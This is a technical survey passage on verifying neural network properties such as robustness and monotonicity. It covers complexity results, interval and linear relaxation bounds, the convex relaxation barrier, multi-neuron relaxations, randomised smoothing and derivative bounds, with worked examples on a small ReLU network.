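Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample to a property is NP-complete, so deciding whether the property holds, which is the same question with "yes" and "no" exchanged, is co-NP-complete. *Reluplex* contained the first proof of NP-completeness, but Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, found gaps in both the argument for membership in NP and the argument for NP-hardness.

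Katz and colleagues proposed the counterexample itself as evidence, but its entries are real numbers, and they did not show that these numbers can be written briefly. Sälzer and Lange instead used the on/off state of every unit. Given the states, the rest is a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time. If a linear program has a solution, it has a short one, so this argument also shows that a short counterexample exists whenever there is one. In *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, Wurm (2024) used the same evidence, together with the output condition that fails, to show that checking whether all outputs stay within given limits is in co-NP. His proof covers local robustness if distance is measured by the largest change or by the sum of all changes, but not Euclidean distance, which leads to nonlinear constraints.

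The other half has to show that the problem is hard. The usual starting point is 3SAT, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause in a list, where a typical clause is "a or b or not c". To encode such a list as a network, Katz and colleagues let inputs near 0 stand for false and inputs near 1 for true. To exclude everything in between, they added units that compute ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) and required the result to lie between 0 and a small number ε. But every x from 0 to 1 passes this test. If all inputs are 0.5, the three parts of each clause add up to 1.5, so every clause counts as satisfied and the network accepts every list.

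A construction that Wurm published in 2026 avoids this problem. Let c(s) = ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1), which limits s to values from 0 to 1. For a variable a with input z, the network computes

c(2z − 1) for "a" and c(1 − 2z) for "not a".

At z = 0.5 both are 0. The network adds the three values in each clause, limits the sum with c, and adds up the results for all m clauses. Call the total M. If every input is 0 or 1, M is the number of satisfied clauses. An input in between never does better than the one it rounds to, because anything that is false after rounding already had the value 0. One last unit computes

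g(z) = ReLU(M(z) − (m − 1)).

If some choice satisfies all m clauses, g reaches 1; otherwise g is 0 everywhere. For example, with the contradictory clauses "a" and "not a", M is |2z − 1| for z between 0 and 1, which never exceeds 1, so g = ReLU(M − 1) is always 0. A program that decides in polynomial time whether any network's output stays below 0.5 could therefore solve 3SAT in polynomial time.

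Sälzer and Lange proved that the problem remains NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, showed that the problem is already hard with two layers and one output for any input region that contains an open set, so the difficulty does not come from the shape of the region. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves hardness for deep networks only four units wide. The problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs is at most a fixed constant, because a program can then try every combination of their states.

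### Monotonicity is equally hard

A program that checks outputs can also check monotonicity if it runs the network twice. Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, described this reduction for general orderings of the inputs. For partial monotonicity, join two copies of the network into one. Give the first copy the input (x_α, r) and the second (x′_α, r), and require x_α ≤ x′_α. The joined network returns the difference

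d = f(x′_α, r) − f(x_α, r),

and f is monotone exactly when d is never negative. This is a question about an output with linear conditions on the input, so SMT and MILP solvers can take it as it stands. Katz and colleagues had already used two copies for global robustness, but completed such proofs only for small networks.

For the small network, the joined version has four units and sixteen combinations of states. Each copy has three possible combinations, and because x ≤ x′, only six pairs of them can occur:

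| First copy, at x | Second copy, at x′ | Difference d | Lowest d |
|---|---|---|---|
| both off | both off | 0 | 0 |
| both off | first on | 2x′ | 0 |
| both off | both on | 0.5x′ + 0.75 | 1 |
| first on | first on | 2(x′ − x) | 0 |
| first on | both on | 0.5x′ + 0.75 − 2x | 0 |
| both on | both on | 0.5(x′ − x) | 0 |

The minimum is 0, which proves that f is monotone without using any derivatives. For any network, the minimum is at most 0 because x and x′ may be equal. A solver with a numerical tolerance of one millionth can therefore show only that the output never falls by more than about a millionth. Liu and colleagues later avoided the second copy of the network by writing a MILP for the derivatives.

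The reduction also works in the other direction. Wurm took the network g from the 3SAT construction and added one input t, between 0 and 1, and one unit:

h(z, t) = ReLU(g(z) − t).

If g(z) = 0, h is 0 for every t. If g(z) is a positive number c, h falls from c at t = 0 to 0 at t = c. So h is monotone in t exactly when g is 0 everywhere, which happens exactly when no choice satisfies all the clauses. A fast test for monotonicity would therefore solve 3SAT as well.

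The same trick turns questions about outputs into questions about monotonicity. To check whether the small network's output ever exceeds 1.2, take g(x) = ReLU(f(x) − 1.2). At x = 1, g is 0.05, so h falls from 0.05 to 0 as t rises from 0 to 0.05. This means h is not monotone, so the output does exceed 1.2. With 1.3 in place of 1.2, g is 0 everywhere and h is constant, so the output never exceeds 1.3.

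Deciding monotonicity is therefore co-NP-complete for ReLU networks, a result that Wurm first published in 2025. He wrote a year later that an output-checking program can decide monotonicity without changes to the solver, once someone has written the code that sets up the two copies. Robustness and monotonicity have the same worst-case complexity, but checking them can take different amounts of time on a given network. Unless P = NP, no method for checking either property can be sound and complete and also run in polynomial time on every network.

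### Sigmoids and rounded numbers

With smooth activations such as the sigmoid, fixing the state of every unit no longer leaves a linear program. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024), a catalogue of hard problems, lists the search for a counterexample as ∃ℝ-hard for many common non-linear activations, meaning it is at least as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. That problem is at least as hard as everything in NP, and probably harder. Wurm derived the matching result for monotonicity and gave it as the reason existing monotonicity checkers either handle only piecewise-linear networks or give up completeness.

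It is unclear whether an exact algorithm exists for the sigmoid itself. A computer cannot calculate e⁻ˣ exactly, and Wurm pointed out in 2024 that it might be impossible to determine which of two outputs is larger. According to *Verisig* (2018), the problem is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture, a statement in number theory about exponentials, is true. Even if the conjecture is false, an algorithm exists that tolerates a small, freely chosen error.

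Most proofs treat weights and inputs as exact numbers, but a deployed network rounds after every operation, and a property that holds in exact arithmetic can fail after rounding. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) seemed to show that rounding makes verification much harder. It proves that verifying networks with fixed-point numbers is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

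Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, traced this result to two other assumptions. The properties in that proof were statements about individual bits, and the number of bits was part of the input. That number could be enormous even when the input was short, because "1,000,000 bits" takes only a few characters to write. If the properties are linear inequalities, as they are for robustness and monotonicity, finding a counterexample remains NP-complete with rounding. It also remains NP-complete for statements about bits if the weights are already in the rounded format. Alsmann and colleagues concluded that solvers could take rounding into account without the problem becoming fundamentally harder.

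Rounding errors in the verifier can also invalidate a proof. Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic for speed. Its developers monitored the accumulated error but acknowledged that this did not guarantee soundness.

### Why solvers often succeed anyway

A completeness proof is about the hardest instances, and the networks in these proofs are logic puzzles in disguise. One might hope that such puzzles depend on exact coincidences among the weights, which the randomness of training would destroy. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, showed that noise alone is not enough. He built networks with one hidden layer and four ReLUs for each clause, whose highest output is

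(m − v)/3,

where m is the number of clauses and v is the smallest number of clauses that any choice leaves unsatisfied. It is already NP-hard to distinguish lists with v = 0 from lists in which v is at least a tenth of m. The highest outputs in these two cases differ by at least m/30. He then added random noise with a standard deviation of 1/2048 to every weight and offset. The effect of the noise on the output also grows in proportion to m, but more slowly than the gap between the cases, and the probability that it changes the answer is at most e^(−m/8).

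So no sound and complete verifier has polynomial expected running time on every network with this kind of noise, unless randomised algorithms can solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time. The theorem still assumes that an adversary chooses the starting network, and Soltanalian stated that it does not show that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

Experiments suggest that many are not. A stable unit doesn't need to be split, so the number of unstable units matters more than the size of the network. In the digit network with 4,804 ReLUs, an average of 121 were unstable around a test image. That still allows 2¹²¹ combinations, but the MILP solver examined fewer than two subproblems per image on average, and none for more than half of the images. Tjeng and colleagues also tested a network with the same layout but different training, which had 546 unstable units. The solver took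 an average of 136 seconds on that network, compared with 3.5 seconds on the first.

Network size is still an obstacle, and *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) puts the practical limit at a few million units. In local robustness problems, the small input boxes help keep many units stable. When Tjeng and colleagues computed l and u for the entire input space instead of the box around each image, the same robustness checks needed an average of about 650 subproblems instead of 2, and the average time rose from 3.5 to 58 seconds. Checking monotonicity over a whole domain provides no small box from which to compute tighter bounds.

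## 2018 to 2019: fast bounds from intervals and linear relaxations

Exact solvers can time out, so from 2017 on several groups gave up completeness and built verifiers that finish after a predictable amount of computation. These verifiers compute a lower bound on the network's output, which proves the property if the bound is high enough.

The methods differ in how much information about the input they carry from layer to layer. The network f(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 1.5·ReLU(x − 0.5), for x from −1 to 1, illustrates the information each method loses. Its true outputs run from 0 to 1.25, and the task is to prove that they stay above −0.1. As before, y₁ and y₂ are the outputs of the network's two ReLU units.

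### Intervals

Interval bound propagation computes a lower and an upper limit for every unit, one layer at a time. Suppose the entries of h lie between known limits. Let μ be the vector of midpoints and r the vector of half-widths. For a linear layer z = Wh + b, the new midpoints and half-widths are

centre of z = Wμ + b,

radius of z = |W|·r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. If an entry of h moves away from its midpoint by at most rⱼ, it moves zᵢ by at most |Wᵢⱼ|·rⱼ, and in the worst case these shifts add up. A ReLU never falls, so applying it to both limits gives the limits of its output.

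*On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) notes that this form needs two matrix multiplications per layer, whereas tracking the two limits directly needs four. The whole calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

In the small network, the input has centre 0 and radius 1. The inputs to the two units have centres 0 and −0.5 and radius 1, so they lie in [−1, 1] and [−1.5, 0.5]. After the ReLUs, y₁ lies in [0, 1] and y₂ in [0, 0.5]. The output weights are 2 and −1.5, so the output has centre 2·0.5 − 1.5·0.25 = 0.625 and radius 2·0.5 + 1.5·0.25 = 1.375, which gives the interval [−0.75, 2].

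An output of −0.75 would need y₁ = 0 and y₂ = 0.5, so x would have to be at most 0 and also equal to 1. An output of 2 would need y₁ = 1 and y₂ = 0, so x would have to be 1 and also at most 0.5. Once the intervals for y₁ and y₂ are known, the calculation ignores that both depend on the same x.

This loss occurs even where the network has no kinks. For x from 0.55 to 0.75, both units are active and f(x) = 0.5x + 0.75, so the outputs range from 1.025 to 1.125. Interval arithmetic gives [0.725, 1.425], which is seven times as wide.

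Gowal and colleagues described interval bounds as quite weak for general networks, and used them mainly because they were fast enough to compute at every training step. Exact methods also use them as a first pass. In *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers*, for example, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) use interval propagation to estimate each unit's range before they encode the network for special-purpose hardware.

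For classifiers, Gowal and colleagues tighten the bounds by merging the last layer with the property being verified. Robustness depends on the difference between two scores, and bounding each score separately ignores the units they share. Suppose the scores are h₁ + h₂ + 1 and h₂, with h₁ between 0 and 3 and h₂ between 0 and 2. Bounding them separately gives [1, 6] and [0, 2], so the lower bound on the difference is only −1. Subtracting the formulas first gives h₁ + 1, which is at least 1.

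### The triangle

Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, kept the input in the calculation and relaxed only the ReLUs. If the input z of a unit lies between l < 0 and u > 0, they replace y = max(0, z) with three inequalities:

y ≥ 0,

y ≥ z,

y ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l).

The last inequality bounds the ReLU above by the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u). Together, the inequalities define a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), the smallest convex set containing the graph of the ReLU between l and u. Stable units need no relaxation because the ReLU is already linear between their bounds.

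The same triangle appears when a MILP solver lets its yes-or-no variable a take any value from 0 to 1. The condition y ≤ u·a means a ≥ y/u, and substituting a = y/u into y ≤ z − l·(1 − a) gives the line from (l, 0) to (u, u). Wong and Kolter note that Ehlers used this relaxation in 2017 as one step of an exact solver.

With these inequalities, finding the lowest output becomes a linear program. For the small network it is:

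minimise 2y₁ − 1.5y₂ for x between −1 and 1, where

y₁ ≥ 0, y₁ ≥ x, y₁ ≤ 0.5(x + 1),

y₂ ≥ 0, y₂ ≥ x − 0.5, y₂ ≤ 0.25(x + 1).

The minimum is −0.375, the same bound the MILP solver started from, and the maximum is 1.5. Both are much closer to the true values than the interval bounds are, but they still don't prove the property.

The minimum again occurs at x = 0, with y₁ = 0 and y₂ = 0.25 instead of 0. The triangle allows 0.25 because it contains the midpoint between the second unit's points at x = −1, where its output is 0, and at x = 1, where it is 0.5. If the same mixture applied to the first unit, y₁ would be halfway between 0 and 1, and the output would be 0.625. But the program relaxes each unit separately, so it can combine the first unit's true value at x = 0 with a mixture of the second unit's values at −1 and 1. The upper bound is loose for the same reason. At x = 0.5, the program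 raises y₁ from its true value of 0.5 to 0.75 and leaves y₂ at 0.

A linear program for a large network has at least one variable per unit, and a robustness proof needs one program for every wrong label. Wong and Kolter considered solving these programs impractical and used their *duals* instead. The dual of a minimisation problem is a maximisation problem in which every permitted solution gives a lower bound on the original minimum. For linear programs with a finite minimum, the best of these bounds equals that minimum. Wong and Kolter showed that the dual has the form of a network run backwards, with a free number α between 0 and 1 for each unstable unit. Any choice of these numbers gives a valid bound in a single backward pass.

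They set α to u/(u − l) everywhere instead of searching for the best choice. They trained a network for handwritten digits to make the resulting bound small, then used these bounds to prove that it mislabels less than 5.8 percent of the test images even if every pixel can change by up to 0.1.

### Linear bounds from the output back to the input

The free number α also has a geometric meaning. It is the slope of a line below the ReLU. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, built their method, CROWN, on such lines. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, developed a closely related system called DeepPoly. For an unstable ReLU both methods use

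α·z ≤ y ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l), with α between 0 and 1.

The lower line is valid for every such α because αz is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative.

To find a lower bound on an output, the program works backwards:

1. It writes the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's units.
2. It replaces each unit that has a positive weight with its lower line, and each unit that has a negative weight with its upper line. The result is a linear function of the values z that enter those units.
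3. It replaces each z with its own formula, a weighted sum of the units one layer earlier, and collects terms.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until only the network's inputs remain, in an expression a·x + d. On a box with centre x₀ and radius ε, the minimum of this expression is a·x₀ + d − ε·(|a₁| + |a₂| + …).

To compute an upper bound, the program swaps the lines. The lines depend on l and u, so the program first runs the same procedure for every unit in the second layer, then the third, and so on.

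The advantage over intervals comes from step 3. When two units depend on the same input, their coefficients on that input add up or cancel before the program computes the worst case. If every unit is stable, the bounds are exact because, as Boetius and colleagues note, linear bound propagation adds no error on compositions of linear functions. In the small network, it returns the true range for x from 0.55 to 0.75.

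For x from −1 to 1, the lower bound uses y₁ ≥ αx and y₂ ≤ 0.25(x + 1):

2y₁ − 1.5y₂ ≥ 2αx − 0.375(x + 1) = (2α − 0.375)x − 0.375.

The lowest value of the right-hand side is −0.375 − |2α − 0.375|. The slope α = 0.1875 makes the second term zero, which gives the best bound, −0.375.

The upper bound uses y₁ ≤ 0.5(x + 1) and y₂ ≥ β(x − 0.5), where β is the second unit's slope:

2y₁ − 1.5y₂ ≤ (1 − 1.5β)x + 1 + 0.75β.

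Its highest value is 1 + 0.75β + |1 − 1.5β|, which reaches its minimum of 1.5 at β = 2/3. Linear bounds with optimised slopes therefore match the linear program exactly, as duality guarantees when both use the same l and u.

Without optimisation the results vary widely. Zhang and colleagues choose the slope that leaves the smallest area between the lower line and the ReLU. This area is (α·l² + (1 − α)·u²)/2. It changes linearly with α, so its minimum is always at 0 or 1: the rule picks 1 if u ≥ |l| and 0 otherwise. DeepPoly's rule is the same except in a tie, when it picks 0. The first unit of the small network happens to be a tie, because l = −1 and u = 1, and the two rules give very different bounds:

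| Method | Slopes α and β | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | none | −0.75 | 2 |
| CROWN's area rule | 1 and 0 | −2 | 2 |
| DeepPoly's area rule | 0 and 0 | −0.75 | 2 |
| Wong and Kolter's fixed choice | 0.5 and 0.25 | −1 | 1.8125 |
| Optimised slopes | 0.1875 and 2/3 | −0.375 | 1.5 |
| Triangle linear program | none | −0.375 | 1.5 |
| True range | none | 0 | 1.25 |

With α = 1, the lower line allows y₁ = −1 at x = −1, although a ReLU's output is never negative, and the bound drops to −2. With α = 0, the line allows y₁ = 0 at x = 1, where the true value is 1. The triangle excludes both points because it enforces both y₁ ≥ 0 and y₁ ≥ x. A single line cannot fully enforce both constraints, and the best slope depends on the rest of the network, which the area rules ignore. Since every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, a program can start from any of these rules,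 improve the slopes by gradient steps and stop when the bound is good enough.

Keeping both lower lines for every unit would avoid the compromise but, as Singh and colleagues explain, would produce too many bounds. Either line could replace each unit with a positive weight, so a sum over p such units would have 2ᵖ lower bounds, and the number would grow again at the next layer.

Linear bounds also work for smooth activations such as the sigmoid, which curves upwards for negative inputs and downwards for positive ones. Where it curves downwards, any tangent lies above it and the chord between the end points lies below. Where it curves upwards, the chord lies above and the tangents below. If the input can have either sign, Zhang and colleagues use a line through one end point that touches the curve on the other side of zero. Singh and colleagues use a simpler method. They draw a line through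 each end point, giving both lines the smaller of the curve's slopes at the two end points. The lines need not be the tightest possible, as long as they stay on the correct side of the curve.

Singh and colleagues also applied DeepPoly to rotated images. A box that contains all rotations of an image up to a large angle is too big to prove anything about, so they cut the range of angles into small pieces, enclosed the images for each piece in a separate box, and proved robustness for each box. They designed DeepPoly to remain sound under floating-point arithmetic, and said that Reluplex and the earlier linear method Fast-Lin did not.

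### What the bounds cost

For a network with m layers of n units each, interval propagation takes a number of steps proportional to mn². Singh and colleagues report that computing a single DeepPoly bound also takes a number of steps proportional to mn². A network has mn units to bound, so the total grows as m²n³, which is still polynomial. Zhang and colleagues give the same total for CROWN. With seven layers of 1,024 units, either method takes roughly 7,000 times as much arithmetic as interval propagation, ignoring constant factors.

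Zhang and colleagues measured the benefit by the largest ε for which they could prove that an image keeps its label. They found it by binary search, because the lines depend on ε. They compared CROWN with Fast-Lin, which always keeps the lower line parallel to the upper one. On a four-layer network for handwritten digits, averaged over 100 images, CROWN raised the certified ε from 0.00823 to 0.00997 and the time per image from 1.5 to 3.6 seconds. On a seven-layer network for small colour photographs, it raised ε by 26 percent, from 0.00134 to 0.00169, and the time from 9 to 17 seconds. These times are for a single processor core. Solving the linear programs exactly took orders of magnitude longer, even on small networks.

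These gains are modest, and a larger certified ε does not show how far it is from the true one. But the speed made it possible to verify much larger networks. *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* introduced DeepZ, a forerunner of DeepPoly that also uses parallel lines. On a network with 88,500 hidden units, DeepZ reached a verification accuracy of 97 percent for pixel changes of up to 0.1, taking 133 seconds on average. Later, *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network* presented GPUPoly, which runs DeepPoly's calculation on graphics processors without losing precision and is much faster on most networks.

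### The convex relaxation barrier

By 2019 there were many fast verifiers, derived separately and using different slopes. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) showed that most of them solve the same problem with varying accuracy. The paper's framework bounds each activation below by a convex function and above by a concave one, and keeps everything else exact. CROWN, DeepPoly, Fast-Lin, DeepZ and the method of Wong and Kolter all fit this framework. For ReLU networks, the tightest such bounds form the triangle, so none of these methods can give tighter results than the best triangle linear program.

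Another group had tried to avoid the relaxation by taking the dual of the original problem, which keeps the ReLUs exact. Salman and colleagues proved that, for ReLU, sigmoid and several other activations, the best bound from this dual equals the minimum of the tightest layer-by-layer relaxation.

The theorems did not establish whether the limit mattered in practice. Existing verifiers only approximated the solution of the linear program, so solving it fully might have closed most of the gap. Salman and colleagues tested this by solving the program exactly. They computed l and u for every hidden unit with separate linear programs, layer by layer, and then solved a final program for each wrong label. The experiments ran on a cluster of 1,000 processor nodes and took more than 22 years of processor time.

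They measured *robust error*, the share of test images that the network mislabels or would mislabel after some permitted change. A projected gradient descent attack gives a lower bound on this share, and certificates give an upper bound. A MILP solver with an hour per problem gives both bounds, which are equal if it finishes every problem in that time. The table shows results for a network with two hidden layers of 100 units that classifies handwritten digits. All figures except ε are percentages.

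| Training | ε | Attack, at least | MILP, at least | MILP, at most | Best triangle program, at most | Wong and Kolter, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 10.06 | 10.16 | 13.48 | 26.41 | 35.11 |
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.37 | 20.43 | 48.67 | 65.70 | 75.85 |
| On attacked images | 0.03 | 4.17 | 4.18 | 5.78 | 10.04 | 13.40 |
| On attacked images | 0.1 | 15.86 | 16.25 | 34.37 | 61.59 | 71.34 |
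| To tighten Wong and Kolter's bound | 0.1 | 13.39 | 14.45 | 14.45 | 17.24 | 18.32 |

In the first row, the true robust error is at most 13.48 percent, but the best program could only prove a bound of 26.41 percent. Wong and Kolter's method, which needs much less computation, gave 35.11 percent. Solving the program exactly removed less than half of that method's excess over 13.48 percent. The comparison needs the MILP results because a gap between a certificate and an attack could also come from a weak attack. In rows where the solver often ran out of time, such as the second, part of the gap remains unexplained.

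In another experiment, they looked for the largest safe ε around individual images. On digit networks trained normally or on attacked images, the attack succeeded at an ε 1.5 to 5 times the certified one. For colour photographs, the ratio was between 1.5 and 2. These figures come from only ten images per data set, but they agree with the robust errors.

Networks trained to have tight bounds did much better, as the last row of the table shows. Salman and colleagues concluded that the barrier need not prevent the training of certifiable networks. It mainly affects the verification of networks that were trained without regard to the verifier.

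Linear relaxation loses precision in three places. It bounds the units of a layer as though their inputs could vary independently within a box. Errors in the early layers also widen the gap between the lower and upper bounds, l and u, in later layers. Finally, every unstable unit adds error, which a verifier can reduce by splitting the problem into cases.

### Treating units together

The triangle is the tightest relaxation of a ReLU only when the ReLU is treated as a function of the single number z. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gets past the barrier by relaxing each unit as a function of all its inputs. For example, let y = ReLU(a + b − 1), with a and b between 0 and 1. The triangle uses only the fact that z = a + b − 1 lies between −1 and 1, and allows y up to (a + b)/2. At a = 1 and b = 0, this upper bound is 0.5, but the true output is 0. The inequalities y ≤ a and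 y ≤ b also hold for all a and b in this range, and the second forces y to 0 at that point. A fast propagation method built on such inequalities gave better results than the best possible triangle program. In the small network, each unit has only one input, so the additional inequalities change nothing.

What the small network needs is a condition that connects its two units. A *multi-neuron* relaxation provides one by enclosing the joint behaviour of several units in a convex set. According to *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024), the first of this kind was k-ReLU, from 2019. As x goes from −1 to 1, the point (x, y₁, y₂) travels along three straight segments between four corners:

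(−1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 0), (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (1, 1, 0.5).

The smallest convex set containing these segments is the set of all mixtures of the four corners. A linear function takes its extreme values at corners, where the output is 0, 0, 1 and 1.25. The bounds are therefore exactly [0, 1.25]. Every point of the set satisfies

y₂ ≤ 0.5·y₁,

which neither triangle contains. It excludes the false solution y₁ = 0, y₂ = 0.25 and gives 2y₁ − 1.5y₂ ≥ 1.25y₁ ≥ 0. This proves that the output stays above −0.1. The price is that k units can have up to 2ᵏ combinations of states, so groups have to stay small.

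Semidefinite relaxations connect units in another way, through products. The conditions y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y·(y − z) = 0 exactly describe a ReLU with input z and output y. The relaxation replaces each product of two variables, such as x·y₁ or y₁·y₂, with a new variable and puts these new variables in a matrix. The matrix must be *positive semidefinite*, meaning that the square of any weighted sum of the original variables, when computed from the matrix entries, can't be negative. Programs can solve such problems in polynomial time, but the matrix has a row and a column for every unit, so 10,000 units require about 100 million entries.

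On the small network, the basic version with limits on each unit's range still gives a lower bound of −0.375. It allows x = 0, y₁ = 0 and y₂ = 0.25 together with the products x² = 1, x·y₂ = 0.25, y₂² = 0.125 and zero for every product with y₁. These values make y₂·(y₁ − x) equal to −0.25, which is impossible in the actual network because y₂ and y₁ − x are never negative. Adding the condition y₂·(y₁ − x) ≥ 0 forces y₂ ≤ 0.5·y₁ and raises the lower bound to the true value, 0.

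Early results on real networks were mixed. Wong and Kolter compared their method with a semidefinite method for networks with one hidden layer. The semidefinite method certified a robust error of at most 35 percent on handwritten digits, while Wong and Kolter's method certified an error below 5.8 percent on a larger network. On small networks with one hidden layer, Wong and Kolter obtained a lower robust error but a higher ordinary error. Salman and colleagues did not include semidefinite methods in their framework, and noted that it was unclear how to extend one such verifier to operations like max-pooling.

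The precision of a relaxation also depends on how one writes the function as a network. The small network's function is unchanged if the second unit receives the first unit's output instead of x:

f(x) = 2y₁ − 1.5·ReLU(y₁ − 0.5), with y₁ = ReLU(x).

Now the triangle for the second unit itself gives y₂ ≤ 0.5·y₁, and the linear program returns exactly [0, 1.25]. Even intervals are exact for a third version,

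f(x) = 0.5y₁ + 0.75 − 1.5·ReLU(0.5 − y₁),

because both paths from x to the output have positive products of weights, so the lowest and highest outputs occur at the two ends of the interval.

*Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) examines which functions have at least one network that a given relaxation can analyse exactly. For any piecewise linear function of one variable, a relaxation that takes all units together is exact for a suitable network with a single hidden layer. With two variables, no finite ReLU network computes max(a, b) in a form that the triangle relaxation always analyses exactly. For a and b between 0 and 1, it gives the usual form a + ReLU(b − a) an upper bound of 1.5, although the true maximum is 1. More generally, no relaxation that treats units one at a time can handle all monotone, convex, piecewise linear functions of several variables exactly.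 These relaxations may therefore give loose output bounds even for a network that is monotone by design.

Multi-neuron relaxations have limits too. The 2024 analysis of them notes that if no layer has more than k units, grouping k units at a time gives the tightest relaxation that works one layer after another. Even that relaxation can be inexact once there are two hidden layers. Take p = ReLU(x) and q = ReLU(−x) for x from −1 to 1, and let the output be

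ReLU(p + q) − ReLU(p − q) − ReLU(q − p).

This is |x| − |x|, which is always 0. The first layer produces (p, q) = (0, 1) at x = −1 and (1, 0) at x = 1, so any convex set that contains both points also contains their midpoint (0.5, 0.5). No input produces that midpoint, and the second layer maps it to 1 instead of 0. Treating both layers together would remove this error, but the tightest relaxation of a whole network is as hard to compute as the original problem.

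### Randomised smoothing

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, certifies robustness without bounding the network's layers. It replaces a classifier with a smoothed version, which returns the label the original classifier would choose most often if Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ were added to the input. If the most likely label has probability at least p and every other label has probability at most q < p, the smoothed classifier gives the same label for every input within a Euclidean distance of (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p = 0.99 and q = 0.01, the distance is about 1.16. The theorem holds for any classifier, but nobody can compute the probabilities exactly for a large network. A program estimates them from many noisy copies of the input,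 so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong, for example one in a thousand. The certificate also applies only to the smoothed classifier, and the original network may still change its label within that distance.

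## 2018 to 2025: from bounds on outputs to bounds on derivatives

A bound on a network's output does not limit its slope. For x from −1 to 1, the outputs of f(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 1.5·ReLU(x − 0.5) lie between 0 and 1.25, but many functions within these limits decrease somewhere. A monotonicity proof that avoids running two copies of the network therefore needs bounds on the derivative. From 2018 on, researchers computed these bounds with the same interval and linear methods they used for outputs, because a network's derivative is also the result of a short computation.

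### The derivative as a computation

By the chain rule, the Jacobian of a ReLU network with n layers is

J = Wₙ Dₙ₋₁ Wₙ₋₁ ⋯ D₁ W₁,

where Dᵢ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit of layer i that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. The weights stay the same for all inputs, so only the states in the D matrices vary. At a kink, a state can be any number from 0 to 1. For the small network, with states s₁ and s₂, the formula gives

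slope = 2s₁ − 1.5s₂.

Programs bound the Jacobian in two stages. They first run linear bound propagation on the network itself to find lower and upper limits on each unit's input, which determine the states of the stable units. They then bound the product over all possible states of the remaining units. For smooth activations, the entries of D are slopes instead of states, and the same limits restrict them. For example, the slope of a sigmoid is 0.25 at zero and decreases on both sides, so its range over any interval is easy to compute.

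### A radius and a sign

The same derivative bounds can prove robustness and monotonicity. For robustness, let g(x) = f_c(x) − f_j(x) be the lead of label c over label j, and suppose that |∂g/∂x_k| ≤ M_k for every feature k throughout the box of half-width R around x₀. On the straight line from x₀ to another point x of the box, each feature contributes at most M_k times its own change to the change in g. If no feature changes by more than r, then

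|g(x) − g(x₀)| ≤ L·r, where L = M₁ + M₂ + … .

The number L is a *local Lipschitz constant*, a limit on how fast g can change inside the box. Since g(x) is at least g(x₀) − L·r, label c stays ahead of label j while r is less than g(x₀)/L. The bounds M_k hold only inside the box, so the certified radius is

min(R, g(x₀)/L),

and the smallest such radius over all rival labels certifies the prediction.

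Suppose a lender approves applicants who score above 1.02, and an applicant with x₀ = 0.7 scores 1.1, a lead of 0.08. In the box from 0.5 to 0.9 (half-width 0.2), both units of the small network are on and the slope is 0.5, so L = 0.5 and the radius is 0.08/0.5 = 0.16. This is exact, because the score drops to 1.02 at x = 0.54. With a half-width of 0.3, the box also contains the steeper piece to the left of 0.5, so L rises to 2 and the radius shrinks to 0.08/2 = 0.04. With a half-width of 0.1, L is again 0.5, but the radius cannot exceed 0.1 because L bounds the slope only inside the box.

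For monotonicity, only the lower bounds matter. If the lower bound on ∂f/∂x_k is at least zero throughout the box, f is monotone in feature k there. If it is −δ, the bound guarantees only that the output falls by at most δ for each unit increase in the feature.

### Fast-Lip

*Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduced Fast-Lin, which bounds outputs with parallel lines, and Fast-Lip, which bounds derivatives. In a network with one hidden layer, each derivative is a sum over the hidden units of the incoming weight times the unit's state (1 for on, 0 for off) times the outgoing weight. Fast-Lip adds up the weight products of all units that are on throughout the input region. For the lower bound it also adds every negative product of a unit that can be either on or off in that region, and for the upper bound every positive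 one. Archer and Wang used nearly the same sum in 1990, but Fast-Lip's smaller input region fixes some of the states.

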